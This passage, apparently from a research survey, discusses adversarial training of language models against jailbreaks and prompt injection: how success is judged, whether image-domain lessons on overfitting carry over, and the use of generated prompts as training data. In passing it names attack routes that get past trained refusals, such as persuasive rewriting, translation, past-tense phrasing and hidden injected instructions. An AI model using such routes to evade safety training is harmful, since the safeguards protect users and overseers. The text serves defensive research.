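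The software that judges whether a reply is harmful is another source of error. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks judged successful were false positives. Mazeika and colleagues found that when simple text matching is used to judge replies, the number of tokens the model generates can change the success rate by up to 30%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of seven models still depended on the measure of success. Model size didn't predict robustness in that study, or within the model families that Mazeika and colleagues tested in 2024.

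A robustness claim is suspect if it rests on the attack used in training, on one reply per prompt, or on prompts not adapted to the defended model. For example, R2D2 was trained against GCG, which never succeeded against it in the *MixAT* tests, but rewriting requests persuasively worked 65% of the time. Sampling ten replies instead of one also raises the chance of getting at least one harmful answer, especially at higher temperatures.

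### Which lessons from images carry over

Reusing old perturbations works for text, since R2D2 depends on it. Attacking the current model instead of a fixed copy also works. When *MixAT* used adversarial prompts generated only against the original model, the "any attack" rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

Single-step attacks look promising because, with CAPO, one step gave about the same robustness as ten and only a slightly worse trade-off with usefulness. But this doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting, since the CAPO runs lasted 360 updates and plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed after nearly 8,000. A longer run that regularly tests the model with ten-step embedding attacks and real text would show whether catastrophic overfitting also occurs in language models.

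Embedding attacks may also be unsuitable for some tasks. *SecPO* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer safe responses on a fixed set of attacked texts left an attack success rate of 1.8%. Six versions with embedding attacks had higher rates, from 2.2% to 7.0%. In one of them, increasing the number of attack steps from five to ten lowered the rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. These results cover only one model and one loss, but they are a good reason to train a baseline on fixed texts before adding an attack to the training loop.

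Robust overfitting, a decline in robustness late in training, is largely untested in language models. R2D2's weakness against rewritten requests is a different problem, a failure to generalise to other attacks. Testing for robust overfitting would require training well past the usual few hundred updates, as would testing weight averaging.

The case for extra data is stronger. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They blame small training sets, citing Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning needs more examples. For each harmful answer, their method has a diffusion language model generate 1,000 prompts that could lead to it and keeps the 16 that work best on the target model. This gives 1,600 prompts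 in all. The method then applies CAT with a KL penalty on ordinary data.

Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods, including CAT and MixAT. They also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on real ones if the two distributions are close. But that closeness is hard to measure for natural language, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution that the proof covers.

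Unlike the CIFAR-10 generators, the diffusion model can add new information, because it learned from far more text than the harmful requests used in training. Generated prompts also don't need a classifier to label them, as generated images do, because every prompt gets the same label, refusal. If a harmless prompt is included, however, the language model learns to refuse it. Selecting prompts that produced harmful answers reduces this risk, but some harmless prompts will remain because the judge mistakenly flags their answers as harmful.
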